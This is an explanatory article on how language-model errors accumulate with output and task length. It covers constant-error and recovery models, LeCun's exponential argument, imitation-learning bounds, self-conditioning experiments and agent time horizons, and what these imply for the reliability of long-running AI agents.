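# How errors accumulate with output length in language models, and what this says about the reliability of AI agents

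## What is error accumulation, and how is the length of a task measured?

Error accumulation is the tendency of language models to go wrong more often as the text they produce, or the task they carry out, gets longer. This happens partly because more steps mean more chances to make a mistake, and partly because an early mistake stays in the text from which the model produces everything later. Error accumulation has become a practical concern with the spread of AI agents, systems in which a language model runs commands, edits files or operates a browser over many rounds, often with nobody watching each one. Whether an agent that works well for ten minutes will also work well for ten hours depends on how errors grow with length.

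Language models write by autoregressive generation, producing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes all the text so far, including the user's request and its own output, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop never erases a token, so even if a later passage corrects a mistake, the wrong token stays in the input for every token after it.

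Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that shows the consequence clearly. They gave models a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. If "alone" is 46, "fault" is −19 and "adult" is 84, the totals should be 46, 27 and 111. A model that writes 37 for the second total and then adds 84 correctly still gets the wrong answer, 121, because of the earlier mistake.

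An error also changes the text the model is continuing, which shifts its probabilities for the next token even when no wrong number is passed on. Researchers call this exposure bias, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats it as the mechanism by which errors compound. An agent's error can also do harm outside the text, for example if a wrong command deletes a file that a later command needs.

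### Steps, hazard and survival

A step is one unit of work that someone can mark right or wrong, such as one addition or one tool call (an agent's request to run a program). The per-step error rate is the chance that a given step is wrong, but papers measure it differently. Sinha and colleagues mark only whether the update itself is correct, so adding 84 to a running total of 37 and getting 121 counts as a success even if the 37 was wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, computes failure rates only among runs whose earlier steps are all correct. These two rates can differ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the chance of failure given what the model has actually generated and the chance given error-free earlier steps. If earlier errors make later ones more likely, the second chance is lower.

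Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, has a name for the clean-record figure. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next small stretch, given no failure so far. A survival curve plots the chance of no failure up to a given length against that length. Task accuracy, the chance that every step of a task is right, is the height of the curve at the task's last step. (Reading the same curve further to the left, as the accuracy of a shorter task, takes an extra assumption, the prefix assumption: that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.)

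Write h₁ for the hazard at step 1, h₂ for the hazard at step 2, and so on. Then

task accuracy = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ),

and this holds whether or not the steps are independent. It has a consequence that is easy to miss. A run leaves the product at its first error, so nothing the model does afterwards can lower task accuracy any further. A tendency to make more errors after an error matters only where a run can still recover, or where somebody gives credit for partial success.

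### The constant-error model

The simplest assumption is that the hazard is the same at every step. If each step succeeds with probability p, then n steps in a row succeed with probability pⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the standard example, in which each step is a token. If the error rate is 1% per token, the probability that a 100-token output is entirely correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this argument in 2023 to claim that autoregressive models are doomed.

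The same formula, turned round, gives the length at which success falls to some chosen level s. Set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues define the horizon length H as the first step at which task accuracy drops below a threshold s. If s is 50%, a model that gets 90% of steps right has a horizon of about 7 steps, because its task accuracy is 53% after six steps and 48% after seven. At 99% step accuracy the horizon is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693.

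For small error rates, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times as long. Small gains in accuracy therefore lengthen the horizon much more when accuracy is already high. Going from 99% to 99.1% moves the horizon from 69 steps to about 77, while going from 90% to 90.1% adds less than a tenth of a step. The "illusion" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper refers to this effect. Scores on a test made of short questions can rise by fractions of a point while the length of task a model can finish multiplies.

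When the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon is also a half-life, because the chance of success halves with every further stretch of that length. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with a working week, in which an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

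Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, tested six models on long tasks in a computer terminal. Most tasks had six segments, each starting from the state the previous one left. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed on average 0.88 of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 0.74. Over six segments, their success rates were 47% and 16%. The averages are geometric means of the pass rates, so the results match pⁿ almost automatically and do not test the formula. They do show how a modest difference per segment becomes a threefold difference per task.

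The model makes three strong assumptions: every step has the same error rate, steps are independent, and there is no recovery from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration and find that their own data violate them. There are also other objections to an exponential fall.

### A flawless output and a correct result

The "no recovery" assumption depends on what counts as success. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) defines accuracy as the probability that the entire output has no errors. This suits arithmetic, where one wrong digit spoils the answer, but it suits essays badly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* uses a looser standard, accepting any output within a set distance of a reference answer.

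Agents are usually judged on the end state. In Huang and colleagues' terminal tasks, the checks query the running software, for example to see whether a client gets an answer from the service, and any correct method passes. An agent can type several bad commands, read the error messages, fix the problem and still succeed. Even in the running-sum task, two errors could cancel out. Sinha and colleagues chose a wide range of values partly to make this rare, and they concede that their task accuracy gives no credit for self-correction.

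If p is the share of commands without errors, pⁿ therefore underestimates an agent's success when mistakes are visible and easy to undo. In such tasks, only the errors that the agent fails to repair compound, and their rate can't be worked out from a count of all its errors.

### Four measures of length

"Length" in these results can mean the number of output tokens, the number of dependent steps (steps that each need the result of an earlier one), the time the agent takes, or human time, which is the time a skilled person needs for the same task.

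Even in a toy problem, the same number of steps can take different numbers of tokens. Sinha and colleagues fixed the total number of additions and varied how many the model had to do per turn (one exchange with the model). Qwen3 32B did worse, and wrote more tokens, when the additions were spread over many simple turns. Gemma3 12B did best with the fewest or the most additions per turn, and badly in between.

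An agent can take more turns than had to happen in sequence. Huang and colleagues measured depth, the number of turns an agent cannot avoid because it must read one output before it can choose the next commands. They told agents how many turns they had, stopped them at that limit, and recorded the smallest limit under which a task passed. Of 296 solved tasks from four machine-generated sets, 94% needed three turns or fewer. In one of those sets, TMax, the typical task needed only one turn, so a model could send every command at once without reading any output, although the set's makers had reported an average of 16.3 turns. Depth is a strict measure of dependence, since a script can chain many operations within one turn, but it is the relevant one for an agent that has to react to what it finds.

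The same audit recorded the other quantities alongside depth. The figures below are for solved tasks. They are medians, except in the last column, which is a mean and includes text the terminal printed as well as text the model wrote.

| Task set | Depth | Turns taken | Running time (minutes) | Context at end (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| FACET | 2 | 7 | 2.1 | 19.3 |
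| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 8 | 2.2 | 16.3 |
| New tasks by Huang and colleagues | 40 | 45 | 12.7 | 67.0 |

How much longer the new tasks are than those in Terminal-Bench 2.0 depends on how length is measured. Their depth is forty times as great, but they take only about six times as many turns and six times as long to run, and use about four times as many tokens.

Human time causes the most confusion because it is given in hours and can be mistaken for the agent's running time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, pays professionals to do its tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent's time horizon is the human time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this as a measure of difficulty and adds that agents are typically several times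 faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR does not count work that splits into independent pieces as one long task, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The time an agent spends working can be far shorter than its time horizon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile turn about 42 minutes. METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, at nearly five hours. These figures are compatible because the five hours refer to how long a person would take, and because users in practice interrupt the agent and give it smaller jobs.

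### Why a result needs a bridge

Suppose a model has an error rate of 1%. If that rate is per step and each step takes 50 tokens, the model's 50% horizon is 69 steps, or about 3,450 tokens. If the rate is per token, the horizon is 69 tokens, which is less than two steps. Converting a result from one measure of length to another requires knowing the ratio between their units and whether that ratio holds as tasks get longer.

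The second condition is the problem. An agent with a constant 1% error rate per step would complete half of its one-hour tasks if each took 69 steps. If four-hour tasks took four times as many steps, it would complete about 6% of them. But if they took only twice as many, it would complete 25%, and a plot of success against human time would make the agent appear to grow more reliable during a task, even though its error rate per step stayed constant.

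Such bends do occur in the data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fitted a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The conversion also varies with the kind of work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, 76% of the tasks that take a person over two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take under half an hour. A METR note (2026) by one of the time-horizon method's main authors gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and adds that the choice of convention for timing people could by itself shift a horizon by more than a quarter.

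In ordinary benchmarks, task length, difficulty and model capability also vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In time-horizon data, as Zhao points out, each task has one length, so comparing lengths means comparing different tasks. An agent may fail a ten-hour task because it has more steps than a one-hour task or because one of those steps is too hard for the agent. Capability varies with length partly because, according to the METR note, benchmark makers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, so longer tasks tend to arrive with newer models. Capability also affects the number of steps. METR attributes the speed of agents largely to their taking fewer actions than people, often writing in one go a program that a person would build up by trial. A doubled time horizon can therefore mean half the errors per step or half the steps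 per task, and the curve of success against human time looks the same in both cases.

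## Must the chance of success fall exponentially with length?

The chance of an error-free output falls exponentially with length only if the hazard, the chance of a first error at each step, does not fade toward zero as the output grows. LeCun's argument that autoregressive models are doomed assumes this, and also that a model never recovers from a mistake. Researchers who trained machines to imitate people had met a similar problem years earlier, and their results help show when errors compound.

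### LeCun's argument

LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, argues that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. In the slides, all possible token sequences form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. If each new token has probability e of taking the text out of the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The slides call this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun proposes a system that searches for a good answer in an internal representation before turning it into text. He was still calling autoregressive models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

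In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) traces the formula to the three assumptions of the constant-error model: errors are independent, the error rate is constant, and there is no recovery.

LeCun concedes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that independence is "a very strong assumption". But the formula doesn't require independence, because the success rates of dependent steps can also be multiplied if each rate is conditional on the earlier steps being right. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) derive the same formula in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, assuming only that there is one correct answer and that each token has about the same error rate when all the tokens before it are right.

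Independence matters when somebody estimates e by counting errors across many outputs. Suppose each output is 100 tokens long and 1% of all tokens are wrong, but the errors all fall in a tenth of the outputs. Then 90% of outputs have no errors, whereas the formula would give 37%.

The exponential formula assumes that a model's error rate is the same at every step, which may not hold. If the error rate is 1% at the first step, half of that at the second, a third of that 1% at the third, and so on, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 93%. With a constant rate of 1%, it is 0.004%. The rate can also rise, which makes accuracy fall faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in repetitive tasks, earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones.

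Even with a constant error rate, long outputs could still be reliable if e were small enough, and the formula puts no lower limit on e. An average solved run of Huang and colleagues' new terminal tasks contains 67,000 tokens. If a model wrote 10,000 of them, a 50% success rate would need an e of about 0.007%. Concluding "doomed" from the formula requires an argument that e cannot become that small, and the slide contains none.

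The third assumption, that a text cannot recover from an error, is harder to pin down because it depends on which errors e counts. In the picture of the two trees, it is true by definition, because a text has left the smaller tree exactly when no continuation can turn it into a correct answer. On this reading, e covers only fatal errors, so a wrong number that the model later corrects does not count. If e covers every slip, the assumption is a claim about how models behave, and it is often false.

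A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong discussion, made this objection early. A model that reasons aloud can write down a wrong estimate, notice the problem and revise it, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer. Another commenter replied that drift is the deeper problem. On this view, if a model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, the probability that a person would write its typical output falls exponentially with length, and the model has to continue text unlike anything in its training data. A third pointed out that improbable text can still be good, since readers need it to make sense, not to closely match what a person would have written. That seems right, but it leaves open how well a model performs on text unlike its training data.

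### Exposure bias and the cost of imitation

Exposure bias comes from a mismatch between training and use. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it, but when it generates text, it predicts each token from those it has already produced. A model trained on correct text may therefore do badly after its own mistakes.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a small model trained on Wikipedia writes worse when it continues its own text than when it continues real text. Real openings improved the scores for quality and variety by less than 1%, even as the openings grew from 20 to 60 tokens. The model even wrote fairly good sentences after an opening of shuffled words, an ability the researchers called self-recovery. However, the scores measured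 how closely the text resembled Wikipedia, not whether it was true. One fluent continuation described an air vice marshal flying Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war.

The mathematics of the problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of a car heading for the ditch, so a program trained on them has little to go on once it drifts. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the cost of such mistakes that grows with the square of the length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

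cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε,

where T is the number of steps, each step costs at most 1, and ε is the learner's error rate in situations that the expert reaches.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) derive the expected number of lost steps in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. If a learner has probability ε of making a mistake at each step, it makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps in a run of length T. Summing over t gives an expected loss of roughly εT²/2 steps when ε is small. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake ruins. With an error rate of 0.1%, a run of 100 steps loses about 5 on average, and a run of 200 loses about 19.

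The chance of a perfect run in this process is (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is LeCun's formula. The same process therefore produces both the square, for the number of spoiled steps, and the exponential, for the chance of a perfect run.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proved a bound of uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to length rather than to its square. For this bound, ε must be the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. Their training method, DAgger, therefore runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily for agents, also trains a model on its own outputs and so reduces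 the same mismatch between training and use.

### When later theory removes the square

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case error must grow with the square of the length, even if the learner can question the expert during practice. Their proof concerns learners that cannot apply what they learn in one situation to another, and so can only guess in situations absent from their data.

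Neural networks do carry lessons over, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed how much this changes. They assume that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, and that it trains with the logarithmic loss, the usual one for language models, which penalises a low probability on the expert's choice. They also assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Then, with high probability, the learner falls short of the expert by at most a constant times

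R × log(number of candidate policies) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and R is the largest total reward. Length does not appear. If the reward is a single point for finishing the task, long tasks cost no more than short ones. If every step earns a point, R equals the length and the loss grows linearly.

The proof relies on the fact that the learner and the expert act identically until their first disagreement, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. Training on the expert's runs can therefore keep the chance of an error anywhere in a run low. If that chance stays below a fixed limit however long the run is, the average hazard has to shrink as runs get longer, which contradicts the constant rate in LeCun's formula. But the theorem assumes demonstrations as long as the tasks. It compares learners trained on short runs with learners trained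 on long ones, and doesn't cover a model whose output has to be ten times longer than anything in its training data.

Quadratic growth can return when the assumptions fail. If each step has separate parameters and a reward, the loss again grows with the square of the length. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of the length, unless single actions have little effect on the outcome. Human writing is partly random in this sense, because many next words are acceptable.

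In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer runs caused no significant loss of performance for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. The loss did grow with length in a language task, where a transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to longer bracket strings needing a more complex expert, so the growth is partly an effect of difficulty.

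*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the model can reproduce its target exactly, which is more realistic for a model of limited size trained on internet text. The paper measures error as the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's and the target's distributions over whole outputs. In its example, some setting of the model's parameters has an error of at most ε² at every length, but next-token training picks a setting whose error grows like ε² times the length until it reaches a ceiling.

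They also proved that this growth occurs in the worst case for every training objective that sums a loss over tokens. An estimator that avoids it exists, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. For a simplified class of language models, they showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth altogether, although extra computation can reduce it when there are only two possible tokens. These worst-case results don't determine how fast errors grow in any particular model, but they rule out a general guarantee that next-token training keeps long outputs as reliable as short ones. The growth is proportional to length, so the results don't imply that success must fall exponentially.

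### A model that can recover

Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with a chain of two states, on track and off track. Let a be the chance per step of going off track and r the chance per step of returning. A model that starts on track is on track after t steps with probability

r/(a + r) + a/(a + r) × (1 − a − r)ᵗ.

If a is 1% and r is 20%, the first term is 95.2% and the second falls almost to zero within 20 steps. At step 500, the model has about a 95% chance of being on track. The chance that it has made no errors by then is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

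On average, the model slips about five times in those 500 steps and takes five steps to return each time, so it spends about 24 steps off track. Doubling the length doubles the number of steps off track, in line with the bound of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. If the model never recovered, it would spend an average of about 400 steps off track.

For a task judged by its end state, 95% is the relevant figure as long as every error can be undone. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account halfway through, doing the remaining steps correctly does not recover the money.

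Some slips, then, can't be repaired. Suppose this is true of one in a hundred, and the other numbers stay the same. The chance of being on track is still about 91% at step 500, but it drops to about 37% by step 10,000. Recovery lengthens the half-life from 69 steps to about 7,300, but the chance of success still falls exponentially. It would stay level only if every mistake could be repaired.

The model also has a fixed r, but in practice r must vary with the kind of mistake. One of the LessWrong commenters suggested that language models would learn to recover from the kinds of mistakes that are followed by good continuations in their training text. Grammar mistakes are very common online, so output should stay grammatical at any length. Published science rarely includes the mistakes made along the way, so it gives models few examples of recovery. The same commenter had GPT-4, a model from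 2023, play chess from a list of moves. It played decently for about 30 moves, then lost track of the board and proposed three moves, all illegal. Bachmann and Nagarajan also mention recovery from outside the language model, by adding a program that checks for errors and backtracks.

### Do only a few tokens matter?

Some tokens are much riskier than others. Bachmann and Nagarajan built an extreme case, in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write down the one that ends at a given goal. After the first step, the model only has to look up which point comes next. The first step requires looking ahead to the goal, and standard training failed to teach this because the models learned to rely on the part of the answer already shown to them during training. With five paths, a model that guesses the first step is right one time in five. Nearly all the risk is in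 that token, so the chance of success is about the same whether the paths have five steps or fifty.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* turns this kind of unevenness into a general objection to LeCun. It proposes that only 5 to 10% of tokens, which it calls key tokens, carry most of the risk. If an output of n tokens has k key tokens, then

chance of success ≈ (1 − error rate of key tokens)ᵏ × (1 − error rate of the others)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

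The paper also suggests that k grows more slowly than n and may stop growing altogether.

The evidence for the 5 to 10% figure is indirect. The main number, about 9%, is the share of tokens in natural text whose prediction depends strongly on distant context. It is not a count of errors, and a model can easily get a token wrong when it depends only on the line above, such as a digit in a sum. Another number comes from experiments in which changing 5 to 10% of the tokens, chosen for their effect, flips a model's decision.

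Even if the share is right, concentrating the errors does not by itself raise the chance of success. If 1% of all tokens are wrong and all the errors fall on 9% of positions, the error rate at those positions is about 11%. A 100-token output is then flawless about 35% of the time, slightly below the 37% that LeCun's formula gives.

Whether the chance of success falls exponentially could depend on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with output length. The table compares four possibilities, each with 9 key tokens in a 100-token output. It assumes that the model gets 5% of key tokens wrong and never errs on the others.

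| Growth of key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 63% | 1% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 63% | 23% | 1% |
| With the logarithm of length | 63% | 50% | 40% |
| Not at all | 63% | 63% | 63% |

A fixed share of 9% belongs in the first row, where success still falls exponentially. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues for the other three rows, but it offers slower growth in k only as a hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Its best evidence that k can stop growing is a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. That result concerns how much earlier text a model needs to keep and doesn't measure how many risky decisions it still has to make. The last row also requires the remaining tokens to be almost perfect.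 If one in 10,000 of them goes wrong, the 63% chance of success at 10,000 tokens falls to about 23%.

Whether the chance of success must fall exponentially with length probably depends on the task. A long essay may depend on a few early decisions, with most of the remaining text elaborating on them. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, each new word requires another addition, so the number of risky steps grows in proportion to length. Huang and colleagues' new terminal tasks typically required about 40 turns, and the agent could make a wrong choice at any of them.

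## Do models make more errors per step after making earlier ones?

Language models that answer without reasoning first make more errors per step when their context contains their own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues showed this in September 2025 by rewriting models' past answers and measuring how well the models continued. They called the tendency self-conditioning and found no sign of it in models trained to reason before answering. Their test was an artificial addition task, and in an agent's work an earlier error can have other effects, because the agent may notice and repair it or may miss it and leave its consequences in place.

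### The running-sum test

The running-sum task gives the model a dictionary of 100 words with their values, and the words to add at each turn. The model only has to look up values and add them, so it needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to plan. The number of words per turn is called the turn complexity, K. A 100-step task can have 100 turns with K = 1 or 10 turns with K = 10.

Sinha and colleagues define turn accuracy as the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given turn. With one word per turn, it equals step accuracy. An update counts as correct even if the total it started from was wrong, whereas task accuracy counts only the runs with no mistake so far.

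The first experiment set K = 1 and tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size.

A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to bring task accuracy below 50% that quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect first turn. The rate probably rose early in the task. Self-conditioning can't explain that rise, because it affects only errors after the first, and those don't change task accuracy. They do lower turn accuracy, which also declined as the task went on.

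Separate tests showed that the difficulty came from keeping a running total while looking up values. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

### Rewriting the past answers

A model's accuracy per turn could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's mistakes, and in an ordinary run both happen at once. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

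The researchers first gave the model a history of 99 turns in which every answer was right, so they could attribute any drop in accuracy since turn 1 to the length of the context. They then raised the share of wrong answers while keeping the number of turns the same, so any further drop had to come from the errors.

Long contexts and earlier errors both reduced accuracy. With a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, although larger models lost less. Three much bigger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history grew, and the three much bigger models declined too. The paper describes this effect, self-conditioning, as stronger in larger models.

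If a model noticed that its last total was wrong and wrote the true one instead, the paper's scoring would count that turn as an error, because the new total would not follow from the previous answer. Such corrections are unlikely to explain the result. With every past answer wrong, a model would have to add 100 values in a single turn to recover the true total at turn 100, and without reasoning even the big models could not add more than about six.

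Models probably make more errors after earlier ones because they learn to continue a text in the manner of what came before. The same ability lets them pick up a task from a few worked examples in a prompt. A history of wrong sums acts as a set of bad examples, and since larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, increasing model size probably would not help.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found a crude form of this in very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After a tool call failed and the error message appeared in the context, the models became more likely to repeat the call. Its probability among four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mostly copying the earlier call regardless of the feedback.

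Counts from ordinary runs are weaker evidence than experiments that rewrite a model's history. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), 18 models answered questions about videos over several turns. They abandoned a wrong answer 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but 23.5% of the time after giving it at least four times in a row. Some of this drop reflects the difficulty of the questions, because harder questions produce longer streaks of wrong answers.

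*Debugging code world models* (2026) makes another comparison, using a model that predicts how a program's variables change as the program runs. Given the correct commands, the model was right about the final state 90% of the time after 128 steps. When it continued from commands it had generated itself, accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. The gap could come from self-conditioning or from a single wrong command, which makes every later state wrong even if the model makes no other mistakes. Turn accuracy avoids this problem because it counts a turn as correct if the model updates the previous state correctly, even when that state was already wrong.

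Self-conditioning also seems to depend on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models in simulated radio dialogues, where they continued from either their own past replies or correct ones. Averaged over all prompts, a correct history made no significant difference on one standard measure of overlap with the reference replies and gave a small gain on another. Under one over-specified prompt, models continuing from their own replies drifted away from the reference within ten turns and never returned, while a correct history kept their similarity to the reference steady for all 36 turns.

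### What reasoning changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Asking an ordinary model to reason did not have this effect. Gemma3 models with step-by-step reasoning in their prompts and histories still got worse as the errors increased. Thinking models may differ because they are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. They may also differ because their earlier reasoning was left out of the history, which gave them less to imitate. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

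The thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals, so they were presumably adding up all the values again each time. That works in this task because every word named so far is still in the context, but an agent can't always work out its current state from the original instructions.

A better ability to recover from errors could also be part of the reason. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks requiring step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered slightly more often.

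Removing old reasoning can also hurt performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), gpt-oss had to compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It could do this when its past reasoning stayed in the context, but its success rate collapsed without it. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies did not help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The model apparently relied on its past reasoning being in the same place as during training.

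Sinha and colleagues also tried several remedies for models without this training. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns improved accuracy considerably, but this both hides earlier errors and shortens the context, so it's unclear which of the two mattered. Telling Gemma3 models to recheck their total at every turn helped at first, but the rechecking then used up the context window. Thinking models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and often failed at the rechecking, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes. Taking a majority vote over several direct answers helped only marginally, even with as many tokens as written reasoning would use.

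### How many steps fit into one turn

Reasoning also increases the number of steps a model can carry out before giving an answer. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest K at which each model gave the correct sum at least 80% of the time. The last column below converts each K into the constant error rate per step that would produce 80% success.

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
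|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, completed more than 100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed after a handful. A single-turn sum is an imperfect test of length because a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore tried chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Models without reasoning could not multiply even two matrices, while models with reasoning again completed much longer chains.

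Newer models have replaced all of these, and the later figures come from different tests. *LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, contains problems that take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve, although leading models can manage each individual step. At its release, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. The problems require planning as well as execution, so the low scores do not mean that the models had become worse at long sums.

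*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests more recent models on writing code for 3D simulations. On one task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as they did on short sequences. However, the long and short simulations are different tasks, so the drop may reflect difficulty as well as length, which makes it weak evidence about self-conditioning.

### Error rates that rise without earlier errors

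Accuracy can fall faster than exponentially even if errors never cause further errors. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three repetitive tasks. The tasks were shifting every letter of a string one place along the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a fixed multiplication table. Not every model did every task. The tests produced 19 curves of accuracy against length.

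A constant, independent error rate fitted none of the 19. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped, passing 50% at lengths between 7 and 344 positions. One formula that fits the curves is

accuracy = exp(−β₀ × N × αᴺ⁻¹),

where N is the length, β₀ is the error rate for a single step, and α is the factor by which the effective rate grows with each added position. If β₀ is 0.1% and α is 1.03, accuracy is 81% at 50 positions and 15% at 100. With a constant error rate, a model at 81% after 50 positions would still be at 65% after 100. Three other formulas describe the data about as well, so the evidence supports the faster fall without singling out this equation.

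The researchers' curves show that a step in a long answer carries more risk on average than a step in a short one, even with no error so far. The researchers infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but they leave the mechanism open. The curves don't show that earlier errors have this effect, because they record only whether the entire answer is right, and further mistakes after the first would not change that. Slips in the reasoning before the answer may be an exception.

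Errors on some other tasks fit a constant rate per step. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined long additions containing exactly 15 carries of an error-prone kind, and for some models each carry seemed to have the same, independent chance of error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a constant rate gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the success rate held steady until a critical length and then dropped.

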